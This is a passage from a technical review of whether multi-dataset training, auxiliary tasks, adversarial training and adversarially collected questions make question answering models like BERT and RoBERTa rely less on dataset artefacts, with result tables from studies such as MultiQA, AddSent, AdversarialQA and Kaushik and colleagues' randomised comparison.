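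If the debiasing view is right, a remedy that breaks a spurious correlation should reduce prediction bias and raise accuracy wherever that correlation doesn't hold. If the breadth view is right, targeted remedies should add little effective robustness (out-of-distribution accuracy beyond what in-distribution accuracy would predict). On the measurement view, accuracy and prediction bias can change independently, so an improvement in one is weak evidence about the other.

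| Remedy | Debiasing view | Breadth view | Measurement view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task learning, including multi-dataset training | Reduces reliance only if the added data contain counterexamples to the artefact | Raises out-of-distribution accuracy if the added data are varied and relevant | Accuracy may rise while reliance stays the same or grows, because the added datasets share artefacts |
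| Adversarial training, by adversarial data collection, a second network or worst-case perturbed inputs | Reduces reliance on the cues that the adversary exposes or penalises | Adds little on naturally collected datasets beyond what a better pretrained model provides | Gains may be limited to test sets built in a similar way |
| Data augmentation | Reduces reliance if the new examples keep the cue but change the answer | Helps if it adds new topics, entities or kinds of question, but not if it only rewords old ones | Gains on a benchmark with a known reversal may come from learning the reversal |

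## Does training on many datasets and tasks reduce reliance on artefacts?

Training on several question answering datasets at once usually raises accuracy on new ones. Whether the resulting models rely less on artefacts is much less clear, partly because "multi-task learning" covers two practices. Multi-dataset training combines datasets for the same task, such as SQuAD and NewsQA. Auxiliary-task training adds a different task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, in the hope that the skill carries over to question answering. Multi-dataset training has the stronger record in question answering, but the most detailed account of how extra training could reduce reliance on a shortcut comes from experiments with auxiliary tasks.

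### One encoder, several datasets

Both practices normally use a shared encoder, a pretrained network such as BERT that turns each input into vectors. A small output layer then turns the vectors into an answer. Datasets in the same format can share this layer too, whereas different tasks usually have separate ones. Training minimises

total error = Σ wᵢ · Lᵢ(θ, ψᵢ),

where Lᵢ is the average of −log p(correct answer | input) over dataset i, θ stands for the encoder's parameters, ψᵢ for those of the output layer, and wᵢ is the dataset's weight. Every dataset changes θ, so what the model learns from one can affect its answers on all the others.

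Researchers usually weight each dataset by how often they draw examples from it. Drawing in proportion to size lets large datasets dominate. *UnifiedQA* (Khashabi, Min and colleagues, 2020) drew equally from datasets of very different sizes, so a given question from MCTest, which has about 1,400 training questions, came up roughly 60 times as often as one from SQuAD, which has 87,000. In the MRQA baseline, Fisch and colleagues instead took at most 75,000 examples from each dataset.

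More elaborate ways of sampling from the training datasets have not clearly helped. Friedman, Dodge and Chen (2021), in *Single-dataset Experts for Multi-dataset Question Answering*, sampled more from the datasets on which the model was furthest behind a model trained on that dataset alone. Average F1 on the six MRQA training datasets was 81.4, against 81.6 for equal sampling. The lack of improvement may be because the datasets were already similar in size. Training order did make a difference for one MRQA team, which got better results from shuffling all six datasets together than from training on one after another.

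### Extra tasks and rare counterexamples

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) covers natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and paraphrase identification, not question answering. In the training data for both tasks, two sentences that share most of their words usually have a positive label, so a model can use word overlap as a shortcut. This shortcut fails on the test sets HANS, for inference, and PAWS, for paraphrase. In PAWS, for example, "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" is not a paraphrase of "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

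They trained models on a target dataset alone, and then together with other inference and paraphrase datasets.

| Model | Training data | Inference, ordinary test | HANS | Paraphrase, ordinary test | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Target only | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT | Target and auxiliary | 83.7% | 68.2% | 91.3% | 45.9% |
| RoBERTa | Target only | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
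| RoBERTa | Target and auxiliary | 86.4% | 72.8% | 91.7% | 51.7% |

The auxiliary data raised accuracy on PAWS by more than 9 points for both models. It raised accuracy on HANS only for BERT, and accuracy on the ordinary tests changed little. BERT's accuracy on PAWS was still 45.9%, below the 50% that random guessing would give.

The auxiliary datasets might have helped by supplying counterexamples, or by making it easier to learn from the few in the target dataset. To find out which, Tu and colleagues deleted counterexamples from each source in turn. The target dataset for paraphrase, QQP, has about 364,000 question pairs from Quora. Only 228 of the pairs they deleted from it were counterexamples with complete word overlap. The main auxiliary dataset, MNLI, had 727 such counterexamples.

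| Examples removed before joint training | BERT's accuracy on PAWS |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| 228 counterexamples from QQP | 38.2% |
| 228 random examples from QQP | 44.3% |
| 727 counterexamples from MNLI | 44.3% |
| 727 random examples from MNLI | 45.0% |

Deleting the counterexamples in the target dataset, which made up less than 0.1% of it, removed 7.7 of the 9.8 points that joint training had added. Deleting the counterexamples in the auxiliary data had little more effect than deleting random examples. The auxiliary data therefore helped mainly by improving generalisation from the counterexamples already in the target dataset.

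The HANS results fit this explanation. HANS tests three kinds of misleading overlap, and one kind makes up 85% of the similar counterexamples in MNLI. BERT's accuracy on that kind rose from 75.8% to 89.5%, but by less than 3 points on each of the other two.

The debiasing view should therefore predict that added data can help even without counterexamples, provided that the original dataset has some. How many it needs depends on the pattern. Models that Tu and colleagues trained directly on about 12,000 examples of each hard test soon reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, whose sentences are longer and more complex. The same mechanism could operate in question answering, where word overlap is also a shortcut, but choosing a span from a passage differs from choosing between two or three labels.

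Extra tasks can also introduce shortcuts. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, point out that a shared encoder has to represent the features that every task needs. If the answers to two tasks are correlated in training, the output layer for one can use features meant for the other. They demonstrated this with images containing two digits, where recognising each digit was a separate task. The irrelevant part of the input accounted for 32.8% of the predictions' sensitivity to the input after joint training, and 26.1% after training on one task. When the correlation between the digits changed, the jointly trained model was also less accurate than the single-task model, at 84.6% against 87.4%.

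That experiment needs two labels for the same input. Each question in a mixture of question answering datasets normally has only one, so this particular risk is probably smaller there. Model size may also matter. In a synthetic experiment, *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (2023) added the auxiliary task of reconstructing clean inputs from noisy ones. This made the model rely more on core features than on spurious ones only when its capacity was limited, because a less restricted model could represent both.

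### Mixing question answering datasets

In *MULTIQA*, Talmor and Berant (2019) compared training BERT on 75,000 examples from a single dataset with training it on 15,000 from each of five (SQuAD, NewsQA, SearchQA, TriviaQA and HotpotQA). The table gives exact match scores on five other datasets. CQ and ComQA contain real users' questions, CWQ and WikiHop require combining facts, and DROP requires reasoning about quantities.

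| Training data | CQ | CWQ | ComQA | WikiHop | DROP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, 75,000 | 23.6 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 13.1 |
| HotpotQA, 75,000 | 27.7 | 15.5 | 22.1 | 10.2 | 9.1 | 16.9 |
| TriviaQA, 75,000 | 35.4 | 19.7 | 28.6 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 18.7 |
| Mixture, 75,000 | 34.0 | 18.2 | 30.9 | 11.7 | 8.6 | 20.7 |
| Mixture, 375,000 | 36.1 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 13.3 | 11.3 | 22.5 |
| The test dataset's own training set | 30.8 | 27.1 | 51.6 | 52.9 | 17.9 | 36.1 |

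The smaller mixture averaged better than any single dataset, although on four of the five tests some single dataset did slightly better. Much of the benefit therefore comes from covering several kinds of question without needing to know in advance which kind will come up. Even the larger mixture did far worse than training on the test dataset's own examples, except on CQ, which has only about 1,300 of them.

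Talmor and Berant also tested a larger BERT model on Jia and Liang's AddSent attack, which adds a misleading sentence to each SQuAD passage. The model scored 66.3 F1 when trained on SQuAD alone and 73.1 when trained on 75,000 examples from each of the five datasets. This is better evidence of reduced reliance on artefacts than a higher score on another ordinary dataset, because the added sentences mislead models that rely on word matching. One possible reason for the gain is that several of the extra datasets pair each question with many retrieved passages, most of which resemble the question without answering it. But the mixture was also several times larger than SQuAD, and a generally more accurate model would do better on attacked passages even if it relied on word matching just as much.

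In the MRQA competition, auxiliary tasks added at most 0.7 F1 to models already trained on a mixture of datasets. The Baidu team tried training on natural language inference and on ranking paragraphs by whether they contain the answer, as well as further pretraining on science questions and search results. They dropped all of this from their winning system, D-Net, which combined two newer pretrained models fine-tuned for question answering and scored 10.7 F1 above the baseline.

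A change within question answering improved scores more. Because BERT can read only 512 tokens at once, systems split long passages into pieces. The baseline discarded pieces that did not contain the answer during training, but Apple's team kept a sample of them and taught the model to reply that there was no answer. Fisch and colleagues report that this raised F1 by up to 1.5 points on the development datasets and up to 4 on the training datasets. It might also discourage shortcuts, because a model that has to reject some passages cannot always choose the closest match, but the competition measured only accuracy.

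Every team in the competition had the same six training datasets, so the results cannot show how much the mixture contributed. Friedman and colleagues came closer to measuring this by comparing RoBERTa fine-tuned on all six datasets together with a separate model for each. Joint training raised average F1 on those datasets only from 80.5 to 81.6. They then gave each dataset its own adapter, a small set of extra parameters inside a shared encoder. Every adapter trained with the shared encoder generalised better than the corresponding adapter trained separately, and the difference was much larger on new datasets than on familiar ones. That suggests a gain beyond what in-distribution accuracy would predict, which is consistent with the breadth view. Averaging the adapters' parameters gave 63.5 F1 on six new datasets, against 62.1 for ordinary joint training.

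### Variety or volume?

Gokhale and colleagues compared multi-dataset training directly with other remedies. They started with BERT trained on Natural Questions and tried four changes:

- Added datasets: the other five MRQA training datasets.
- Augmentation: altered copies of the training examples. The main description has these as small edits to the wording of each question, but a summary table in the same paper lists question generation instead.
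- Debiasing: a method that gives less weight to examples that simple shortcut models can solve.
- Filtering: discarding the 90% of examples that models answered best without seeing the question.

The table gives exact match scores on Natural Questions, on six new datasets, and on Natural Questions with altered wording, such as swapped characters or synonyms.

| Test set | Baseline | Added datasets | Augmentation | Debiasing | Filtering |
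|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 63.76 | 65.07 | 63.84 | 64.58 | 49.56 |
| DROP | 20.09 | 26.88 | 19.23 | 20.83 | 9.25 |
| RACE | 19.29 | 27.45 | 19.73 | 19.73 | 11.72 |
| BioASQ | 33.91 | 45.01 | 32.31 | 34.64 | 20.94 |
| TextbookQA | 28.61 | 40.52 | 28.54 | 31.20 | 19.63 |
| RelationExtraction | 62.82 | 72.86 | 61.97 | 63.64 | 45.28 |
| DuoRC | 32.71 | 43.44 | 32.31 | 35.98 | 21.45 |
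| Average of the six new datasets | 32.91 | 42.69 | 32.35 | 34.34 | 21.38 |
| Altered wording | 59.54 | 60.98 | 60.50 | 60.58 | 47.38 |

Adding datasets raised the average on new datasets by 9.8 points, compared with 1.4 for debiasing. Augmentation barely changed it, and filtering lowered it by 11.5 points. On altered wording, the three methods that helped were within half a point of each other, so adding datasets had a large advantage only on new sources.

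The two largest effects coincide with the two largest changes in the amount of training data. Natural Questions has about 104,000 training examples in MRQA, and all six datasets together have about 517,000. Filtering would leave only about 10,000. The loss from filtering is therefore weak evidence about whether removing shortcut-friendly examples is a good idea. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Gokhale and colleagues compared filtered data with random samples of the same size, and the random samples gave better out-of-distribution accuracy. They did not make this comparison for question answering.

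Volume alone is unlikely to explain the gain from added datasets, since augmentation doubled the number of examples without helping. Talmor and Berant's mixtures provide a better control. Replacing SQuAD with a mixture of the same size raised average exact match by 7.5 points, while making the mixture five times larger added only another 1.9. However, the first gain depends on which dataset is replaced, since replacing TriviaQA with the mixture added only 2.0 points.

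Varying the passages can help even when the questions stay the same. TriviaQA has three versions, which pair its questions with passages from Google, Bing or Wikipedia. Training on all three instead of only the Google version raised exact match on the Google version from 60.7 to 67.7, although it also tripled the number of examples.

### What the mixture contains

Training on a mixture of datasets could reduce reliance on artefacts if each shortcut works in some datasets and fails in others. Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020) measured how far this is true in *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*. They built four deliberately limited models. Three received only part of the input: the question word, the passage sentence most similar to the question, or the passage without the question. The fourth was a very small network.

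| Dataset | Solved by at least one limited model | Solved by all four |
|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | 31.8% | 1.0% |
| TriviaQA | 58.1% | 6.2% |
| SQuAD | 61.9% | 3.4% |
| Natural Questions | 64.8% | 23.2% |
| HotpotQA | 74.5% | 6.9% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on all five datasets is less likely to learn these patterns because the datasets contain them to different degrees. If so, their debiasing method should help less after multi-dataset training. It raised out-of-distribution exact match by 2.4 points after training on Natural Questions alone and by 1.1 points after training on all five. But the gain was only 0.8 points after training on TriviaQA alone, so a small gain does not reliably show that mixing datasets has removed a shortcut. The method also trains the model to imitate other question answering models' probabilities. In one version, the out-of-distribution gain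 disappeared without this step, so debiasing may not have caused the gain.

Training on some datasets may increase reliance on artefacts. Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa on one dataset at a time and measured its relative loss of accuracy on SQuAD questions that known shortcuts could not solve. The average loss was about 3% after training on SQuAD, NewsQA or Natural Questions, but 15% after TriviaQA and 16% after SearchQA. The measure may explain part of this difference, because the same gap in points is a larger relative loss for a less accurate model. Still, Apple's MRQA team used less data from these same two datasets, TriviaQA and SearchQA, to improve accuracy. Because each model was trained on a single dataset, these results do not show how much a model trained on the whole mixture would rely on the same shortcuts.

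### From question formats to instructions

Khashabi and colleagues extended multi-dataset training to four formats: selecting a span, writing a free answer, choosing from a list and answering yes or no. They converted every question to plain text and trained T5, a model that writes its answers, on eight datasets. They tested the resulting model, UnifiedQA, on 12 datasets it had not trained on.

UnifiedQA averaged 60.7, while the best of four models trained on a single format averaged 45.8. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because a model trained only on multiple-choice questions often fails to answer yes-or-no questions with "yes" or "no". For each test, the table instead compares UnifiedQA with the single-format model trained on that test's format. A contrast set is a set of test examples that experts have edited to depart from the original dataset's usual patterns.

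| Test dataset | Format | Model trained on that format | UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | Span | 58.7 | 58.9 |
| Quoref | Span | 64.7 | 63.5 |
| Quoref contrast set | Span | 53.3 | 55.3 |
| ROPES | Span | 43.4 | 67.0 |
| ROPES contrast set | Span | 29.4 | 45.5 |
| DROP | Free answer | 30.7 | 32.5 |
| DROP contrast set | Free answer | 36.8 | 40.1 |
| QASC | List | 67.9 | 68.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | List | 75.9 | 76.2 |
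| NP-BoolQ | Yes/no | 79.1 | 81.3 |
| BoolQ contrast set | Yes/no | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| MultiRC | Yes/no | 91.7 | 59.9 |
| Average | | 59.2 | 60.7 |

On this comparison, the average advantage shrinks from 15 points to 1.5, with a large gain on ROPES and a large loss on MultiRC. The contrast sets give mixed evidence about artefacts. UnifiedQA scored higher than the single-format model on all four. Between the original test and the contrast set, its score fell less than the single-format model's on Quoref (8.2 points against 11.4) but more on ROPES (21.5 against 14.0). The Quoref contrast set has only 700 questions, so a difference of 2 points on it could be due to chance.

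Instruction tuning takes the idea further by fine-tuning a model on many tasks, each described in words. Flan-T5, for example, was trained on more than 1,800 tasks, including SQuAD. SQuAD questions are therefore in-distribution for Flan-T5 but not for T0, a similar model trained without SQuAD. Mikula and colleagues included both models when they measured prediction bias.

Many developers now add reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. According to *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used it to train on several domains together, while the developers of GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash trained a separate model for each domain and then merged the models.

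Recent experiments have started to separate variety from volume in this kind of training, though on other tasks. *Forge* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on three and on ten types of optimisation problem, with about the same total amount of data. The average score on out-of-distribution benchmarks was 53.0 with three types and 53.6 with ten, a very small advantage for variety. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied only the source of the prompts and the type of reward. Gains on open-ended tasks kept growing as the researchers added chat prompts, so volume still mattered.

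Adding tasks also makes it more likely that one of them closely resembles the test, and it leaves less training time for each. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) describes controls for both problems. The researchers trained some models without the tasks most closely related to the test, and trained another for twice as long so that it trained on each of its 16 tasks as often as a model with eight tasks did. Similar controls in question answering would remove the training dataset most like the test and match how often models train on each remaining dataset.

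## Does training on examples written to fool models make them more robust?

Training a model on examples designed to fool it usually makes it better at similar examples. On naturally collected datasets, such training is usually no better than training on the same number of ordinary questions, and often worse. Researchers have tried adding automatically generated attack sentences to training passages. They have also tried adversarial data collection, in which people write questions while a model answers them and earn a reward for those it gets wrong. The experiments described here date from 2017 to 2021 and use fine-tuned models such as BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa.

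### Retraining on attack sentences

An obvious defence against the AddSent attack is to train on its misleading sentences. Jia and Liang generated one for each training question but left the grammar uncorrected, because paying people to fix it would have cost too much. They trained BiDAF from scratch on both the original and altered examples, then tested it on AddSent and a variant, AddSentMod. The variant puts the misleading sentence at the start of the passage and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" when the answer is a person.

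| Test set | F1, original training data | F1, attack sentences added |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

F1 doubled on AddSent but rose by only 4.9 points on AddSentMod. Jia and Liang concluded that BiDAF had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. Neither rule requires comparing the added sentence with the question, so the model had learned a shortcut based on a new artefact in the altered examples.

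Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tried to remove both regularities. Their method, AddSentDiverse, inserts the sentence at a random place and takes the fake answer from any SQuAD training question whose answer has the same type. They trained a stronger model related to BiDAF, with pretrained word vectors, on data in which 20% of the examples were altered. The table gives F1 scores.

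| Training data | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | Sentence at the start | Sentence at a random place | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

Moving the distractor sentence to the start lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5.1, so position was the more important shortcut. A model trained with the sentence always at the start scored 79.8 when it was there and 60.2 when it was at the end. Training on AddSentDiverse gave nearly the same F1 on all four attacks and lowered F1 on ordinary SQuAD by 1.2 points.

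The model still did 6.5 points worse on AddSent than on ordinary questions. Wang and Bansal suspected that antonyms were the cause. The attack uses them to alter the question, and word vectors represent them poorly. They added a feature marking each word in the question or passage that had an antonym in the other, and a similar feature for synonyms. In a model trained on AddSentDiverse, these features raised F1 to 78.9 on AddSent and 84.5 on ordinary SQuAD. They argue that a model needs adversarial examples to learn how to use the features, but the features raised F1 on AddSent by about 2 points with or without such examples.

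In all these tests, the added sentence was built from an altered copy of the question, as in training. The model had learned to resist that kind of sentence wherever it appeared. The tests did not measure whether it also relied less on word matching in ordinary passages.

### False documents for multi-hop questions

Attack examples can also target a specific failure of reasoning. HotpotQA questions are supposed to require facts from two Wikipedia articles, which the model receives along with eight others. For example, one question asks what the IFFHS, a football statistics organisation, voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. The model is meant to find out that his father is Peter Schmeichel and then look up Peter's award. It can skip the first step by searching for "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992", because only one of the ten documents contains a matching fact. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*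 (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) found this kind of shortcut in 26 of 50 sampled questions that link two articles through a shared person or thing.

To block it, they copied the document containing the answer and changed "World's Best Goalkeeper" to "World's Best Defender". They also replaced the name linking the two articles with the title of a random article, so the copy no longer answered the question. A model could have identified the fake because no other document among the ten would have mentioned that title, so Jiang and Bansal added a genuine document that did. They inserted four false documents for each real one containing the answer, and left comparison questions, up to 21% of the test set, unchanged.

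The one-step model in the table is similar to BiDAF. The two-step model focuses on different parts of the question in turn and also learns to find the linking name. "Evidence labels" means that the model also learned to identify the sentences that HotpotQA marks as needed for the answer. The scores are exact match.

| Model | Ordinary training, ordinary test | Ordinary training, attacked test | Adversarial training, ordinary test | Adversarial training, attacked test |
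|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 42.32 | 26.67 | 41.55 | 37.65 |
| One-step, evidence labels | 43.12 | 34.00 | 45.12 | 44.65 |
| Two-step | 47.68 | 34.71 | 45.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-step, evidence labels | 46.41 | 32.30 | 47.08 | 46.87 |

Adversarial training reduced the one-step model's drop in score under attack from 15.7 points to 3.9. Adding evidence labels almost eliminated the drop in both models. The labels may help because they identify the sentences that support an answer, while a false document only indicates that one particular answer is wrong.

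The models trained on attacks still lost between 1.2 and 3.5 points when Jiang and Bansal doubled the number of false documents. In 95.4% of the one-step model's remaining failures under the original attack, the predicted answer included text from a false document. The same procedure produced the false documents for training and testing, so the results don't show how the models would handle a different kind of distraction.

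### People writing questions to beat a model

In adversarial data collection, people write questions intended to fool a model. They can vary their questions more than a fixed program can, and they can look for weaknesses that nobody has identified in advance. Bartolo and colleagues built AdversarialQA this way, with workers writing questions about SQuAD passages to fool models trained on SQuAD. If the model's answer had an F1 above 40% against the worker's, it counted as correct and the worker had to try again. The model could therefore answer "New York City" and be marked correct when the worker had chosen "New York".

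They did this separately with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, collecting 10,000 training questions, 1,000 development questions and 1,000 test questions for each. Workers beat BiDAF on 59.4% of attempts and RoBERTa on 44.0%. In a sample of 100 questions from each dataset, 57% of SQuAD questions had answers stated almost word for word in the passage, compared with 8% of the questions that beat BiDAF.

Some of these questions fool a model because of chance effects in a single training run. The original RoBERTa scored 5.9 F1 on the test questions that had fooled it. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained it on the same data with a different random starting point, it scored 26.7 F1.

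They then trained a new RoBERTa on each set of 10,000 questions, and another on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. The table gives F1 scores.

| Training questions | SQuAD | Beat BiDAF | Beat BERT | Beat RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Beat BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Beat BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
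| Beat RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

Questions that beat the weakest model were the most useful for training on almost every test. They raised F1 on Natural Questions by 4.1 points and lowered it on SQuAD by 2.8. Questions that beat RoBERTa lowered both, by 1.2 and 10.7 points. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that questions become less like ordinary ones as the model in the loop gets stronger. The large gains on DROP fit this pattern, because its creators also collected it with BiDAF in the loop. (The DROP and Natural Questions scores are not strictly out-of-distribution, since Bartolo and colleagues used development data from both to choose training settings.)

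The losses on SQuAD disappeared when the adversarial questions were added to the full SQuAD training set instead of replacing it. With all three adversarial sets added, RoBERTa scored 86.9 on SQuAD, compared with 86.3 when trained on SQuAD alone, and its score on the questions that beat RoBERTa rose from 26.7 to 52.7. However, this also added 30,000 training questions. Even in the comparison between sets of equal size, the SQuAD questions came from different workers, who wrote them several years earlier under different instructions. Any of these differences could have affected the scores.

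### A randomised comparison

Kaushik and colleagues removed most of these differences by randomly assigning crowdworkers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a similar pretrained model), and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model involved. Each group wrote five questions for each of the same 10,000 passages, which were the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles. The groups received nearly identical instructions and the same base pay, but workers in the first two earned a $0.15 bonus for each question that fooled the model. In total, 741 people wrote over 150,000 questions.

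Kaushik and colleagues also matched the training sets. For each passage on which workers had fooled BERT at least once, they counted the questions that had fooled it. If there were two, for example, they put those two in the first set, two chosen at random from all the attempts to fool BERT in the second, and two random ordinary questions in the third. The second set let them separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. Each set had about 11,300 questions. They built three more sets for ELECTRA in the same way, with about 14,600 questions each.

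They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times each on every set and tested them on AdversarialQA and the 12 MRQA datasets below. The table gives RoBERTa's average exact match for the three sets built around BERT.

| Test set | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random attempts to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, beat BiDAF | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
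| AdversarialQA, beat BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| AdversarialQA, beat RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| BioASQ | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| DuoRC | 31.4 | 36.7 | 41.1 |
| RelationExtraction | 67.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 |
| RACE | 28.2 | 31.6 | 29.5 |
| TextbookQA | 25.4 | 29.8 | 35.6 |
| HotpotQA | 46.5 | 50.7 | 52.0 |
| Natural Questions | 41.6 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
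| SearchQA | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| Average of the 12 MRQA datasets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

Models trained on questions that fooled BERT scored 6.3 to 10.2 points higher on AdversarialQA than models trained on ordinary questions (the text of the paper gives 6.2 to 9.3). On the MRQA datasets, they scored 5.9 points lower on average and did worse on every dataset except DROP, which is itself adversarial.

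The pattern was similar for BERT, which did significantly better on nine of the 12 MRQA datasets when trained on ordinary questions rather than adversarial ones. Its results are less reliable, because its scores after training on adversarial questions varied widely between runs. On AdversarialQA, training on adversarial questions gave no advantage when ELECTRA was both the model that workers tried to fool and the model being trained.

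Models trained on randomly chosen attempts to fool BERT scored higher on all 12 MRQA datasets than models trained only on successful attempts. Their average score was only 1.3 points below that of models trained on ordinary questions. On AdversarialQA, random and successful attempts worked about equally well as training data. Kaushik and colleagues infer that trying to fool a model affects the data more than succeeding does. The successful questions may also contain more mistakes, because when the reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is counted as fooled. Bartolo and colleagues found that for 17% of the questions that fooled RoBERTa, none of three other people gave an answer matching the writer's.

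Ordinary questions still gave the best results when Kaushik and colleagues added each set to the 23,100 Natural Questions examples used to train the original models. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 on the 12 datasets when trained on the original data alone. Adding ordinary questions raised the average to 47.7, and adding random attempts raised it to 47.0. Adding only the questions that fooled BERT lowered it to 42.2, even though they made the training set about 50% larger.

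These results support the breadth view's prediction that adversarial training adds little on naturally collected datasets. They are weaker evidence against the debiasing view, because Kaushik and colleagues measured only accuracy, which can fall even when a model relies less on shortcuts. In direct measurements, models trained on AdversarialQA do rely little on known shortcuts.

### What people ask when they try to fool a model

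Kaushik and colleagues assigned the workers at random, so differences between the groups' questions are due to the presence of a model and the bonus for beating it. The table shows how often questions start with particular words in the three development sets built around BERT, each with 1,130 questions.

| First word | Fooled BERT | Random attempts | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 587 | 492 | 416 |
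| Who | 159 | 182 | 220 |
| When | 50 | 103 | 148 |

Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at finding dates and people, and that workers noticed this and stopped asking about them. This would explain why even the random attempts contain fewer "when" questions than the ordinary set. In samples of 100 questions, 11 of the questions that fooled BERT required numerical reasoning, compared with 18 of the random attempts and 7 of the ordinary questions. This difference may be why training on the adversarial questions helped with DROP's questions about quantities. The questions written to fool ELECTRA also shifted away from dates, but not towards numerical reasoning.

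A few workers ignored the instructions and asked about the text itself, such as which number in the passage was one less than the largest. Such questions can earn a bonus quickly, but they have little in common with those in the MRQA datasets. Rewarding workers for fooling a model therefore changes the mix of questions, and the resulting training data contains fewer of the common kinds that the model already handled fairly well. Kaushik and colleagues propose asking workers to edit existing questions until the model fails, which should keep the new questions closer to the ordinary mix.

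The models in the loop may also explain why their results look worse than those of Bartolo and colleagues. BERT and ELECTRA are much stronger than BiDAF, and the questions written to fool BiDAF transferred best to Natural Questions.

### Larger sets and repeated rounds

Kaushik and colleagues collected one round of questions and trained on fewer than 15,000 adversarial examples at a time. The method may need more data than that. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) describes how to produce more cheaply, by training a question generator on AdversarialQA and 10,000 SQuAD questions.

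One model picks likely answers from a passage, and the generator writes a question for each. For a passage about the television villain the Master and the answer "Derek Jacobi", a generator trained only on SQuAD wrote "Who portrayed the Master in the 2007 episode 'Utopia'?" The combined training produced "Who re-introduced the character of the Master?", which gives a model fewer words to match in the passage. Six question answering models then answer each question. If at least five give the intended answer, the pair is kept. If fewer than five do, but at least two give the same answer, that answer replaces the original. If no two agree, the question is discarded.

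The researchers first trained RoBERTa on 314,811 of these questions and then on SQuAD and AdversarialQA. Another version also used 1.5 million generated questions about other Wikipedia passages. To see how easily people could fool each model, they assigned crowdworkers at random to one of four models and paid a bonus for each verified error. They calculated the error rate separately for each worker and then averaged it over the n workers, so that a few prolific people could not dominate the result:

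error rate = (1/n) Σ (verified errors found by worker i / questions asked by worker i).

| Training data | F1, beat BiDAF | F1, beat BERT | F1, beat RoBERTa | Error rate with new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 73.9 | 64.8 | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| The same, after 314,811 generated questions | 76.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| The same, after about 1.8 million generated questions | 76.2 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 12.3% |

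Training on generated questions halved how often workers fooled the model. This is better evidence of robustness than a gain on AdversarialQA, because the workers were free to ask new questions. But the model trained on 1.8 million generated questions was easier to fool than the one trained on 314,811.

The generated questions also improved results on nine of the 12 MRQA datasets, by up to 8.8 F1 on SearchQA. However, training on the larger generated set lowered F1 on TriviaQA from 70.8 to 65.5. On the six MRQA datasets that the competition had not used for training, the same model averaged 65.1 F1, compared with 59.7 for the model trained on SQuAD alone. Over 60% of that gain came from DROP, where F1 rose from 52.7 to 73.0.

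It is unclear how much of the MRQA improvement came from the questions being adversarial. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained RoBERTa only on generated questions, about 87,600 from each generator. RoBERTa scored higher with questions from the generator trained on both datasets than with questions from the one trained only on SQuAD, by 11.8 F1 on the questions that had fooled BERT and by 2.1 F1 on SQuAD. The MRQA comparison did not include a SQuAD-only generator as a control, so a similar number of generated ordinary questions might have helped just as much.

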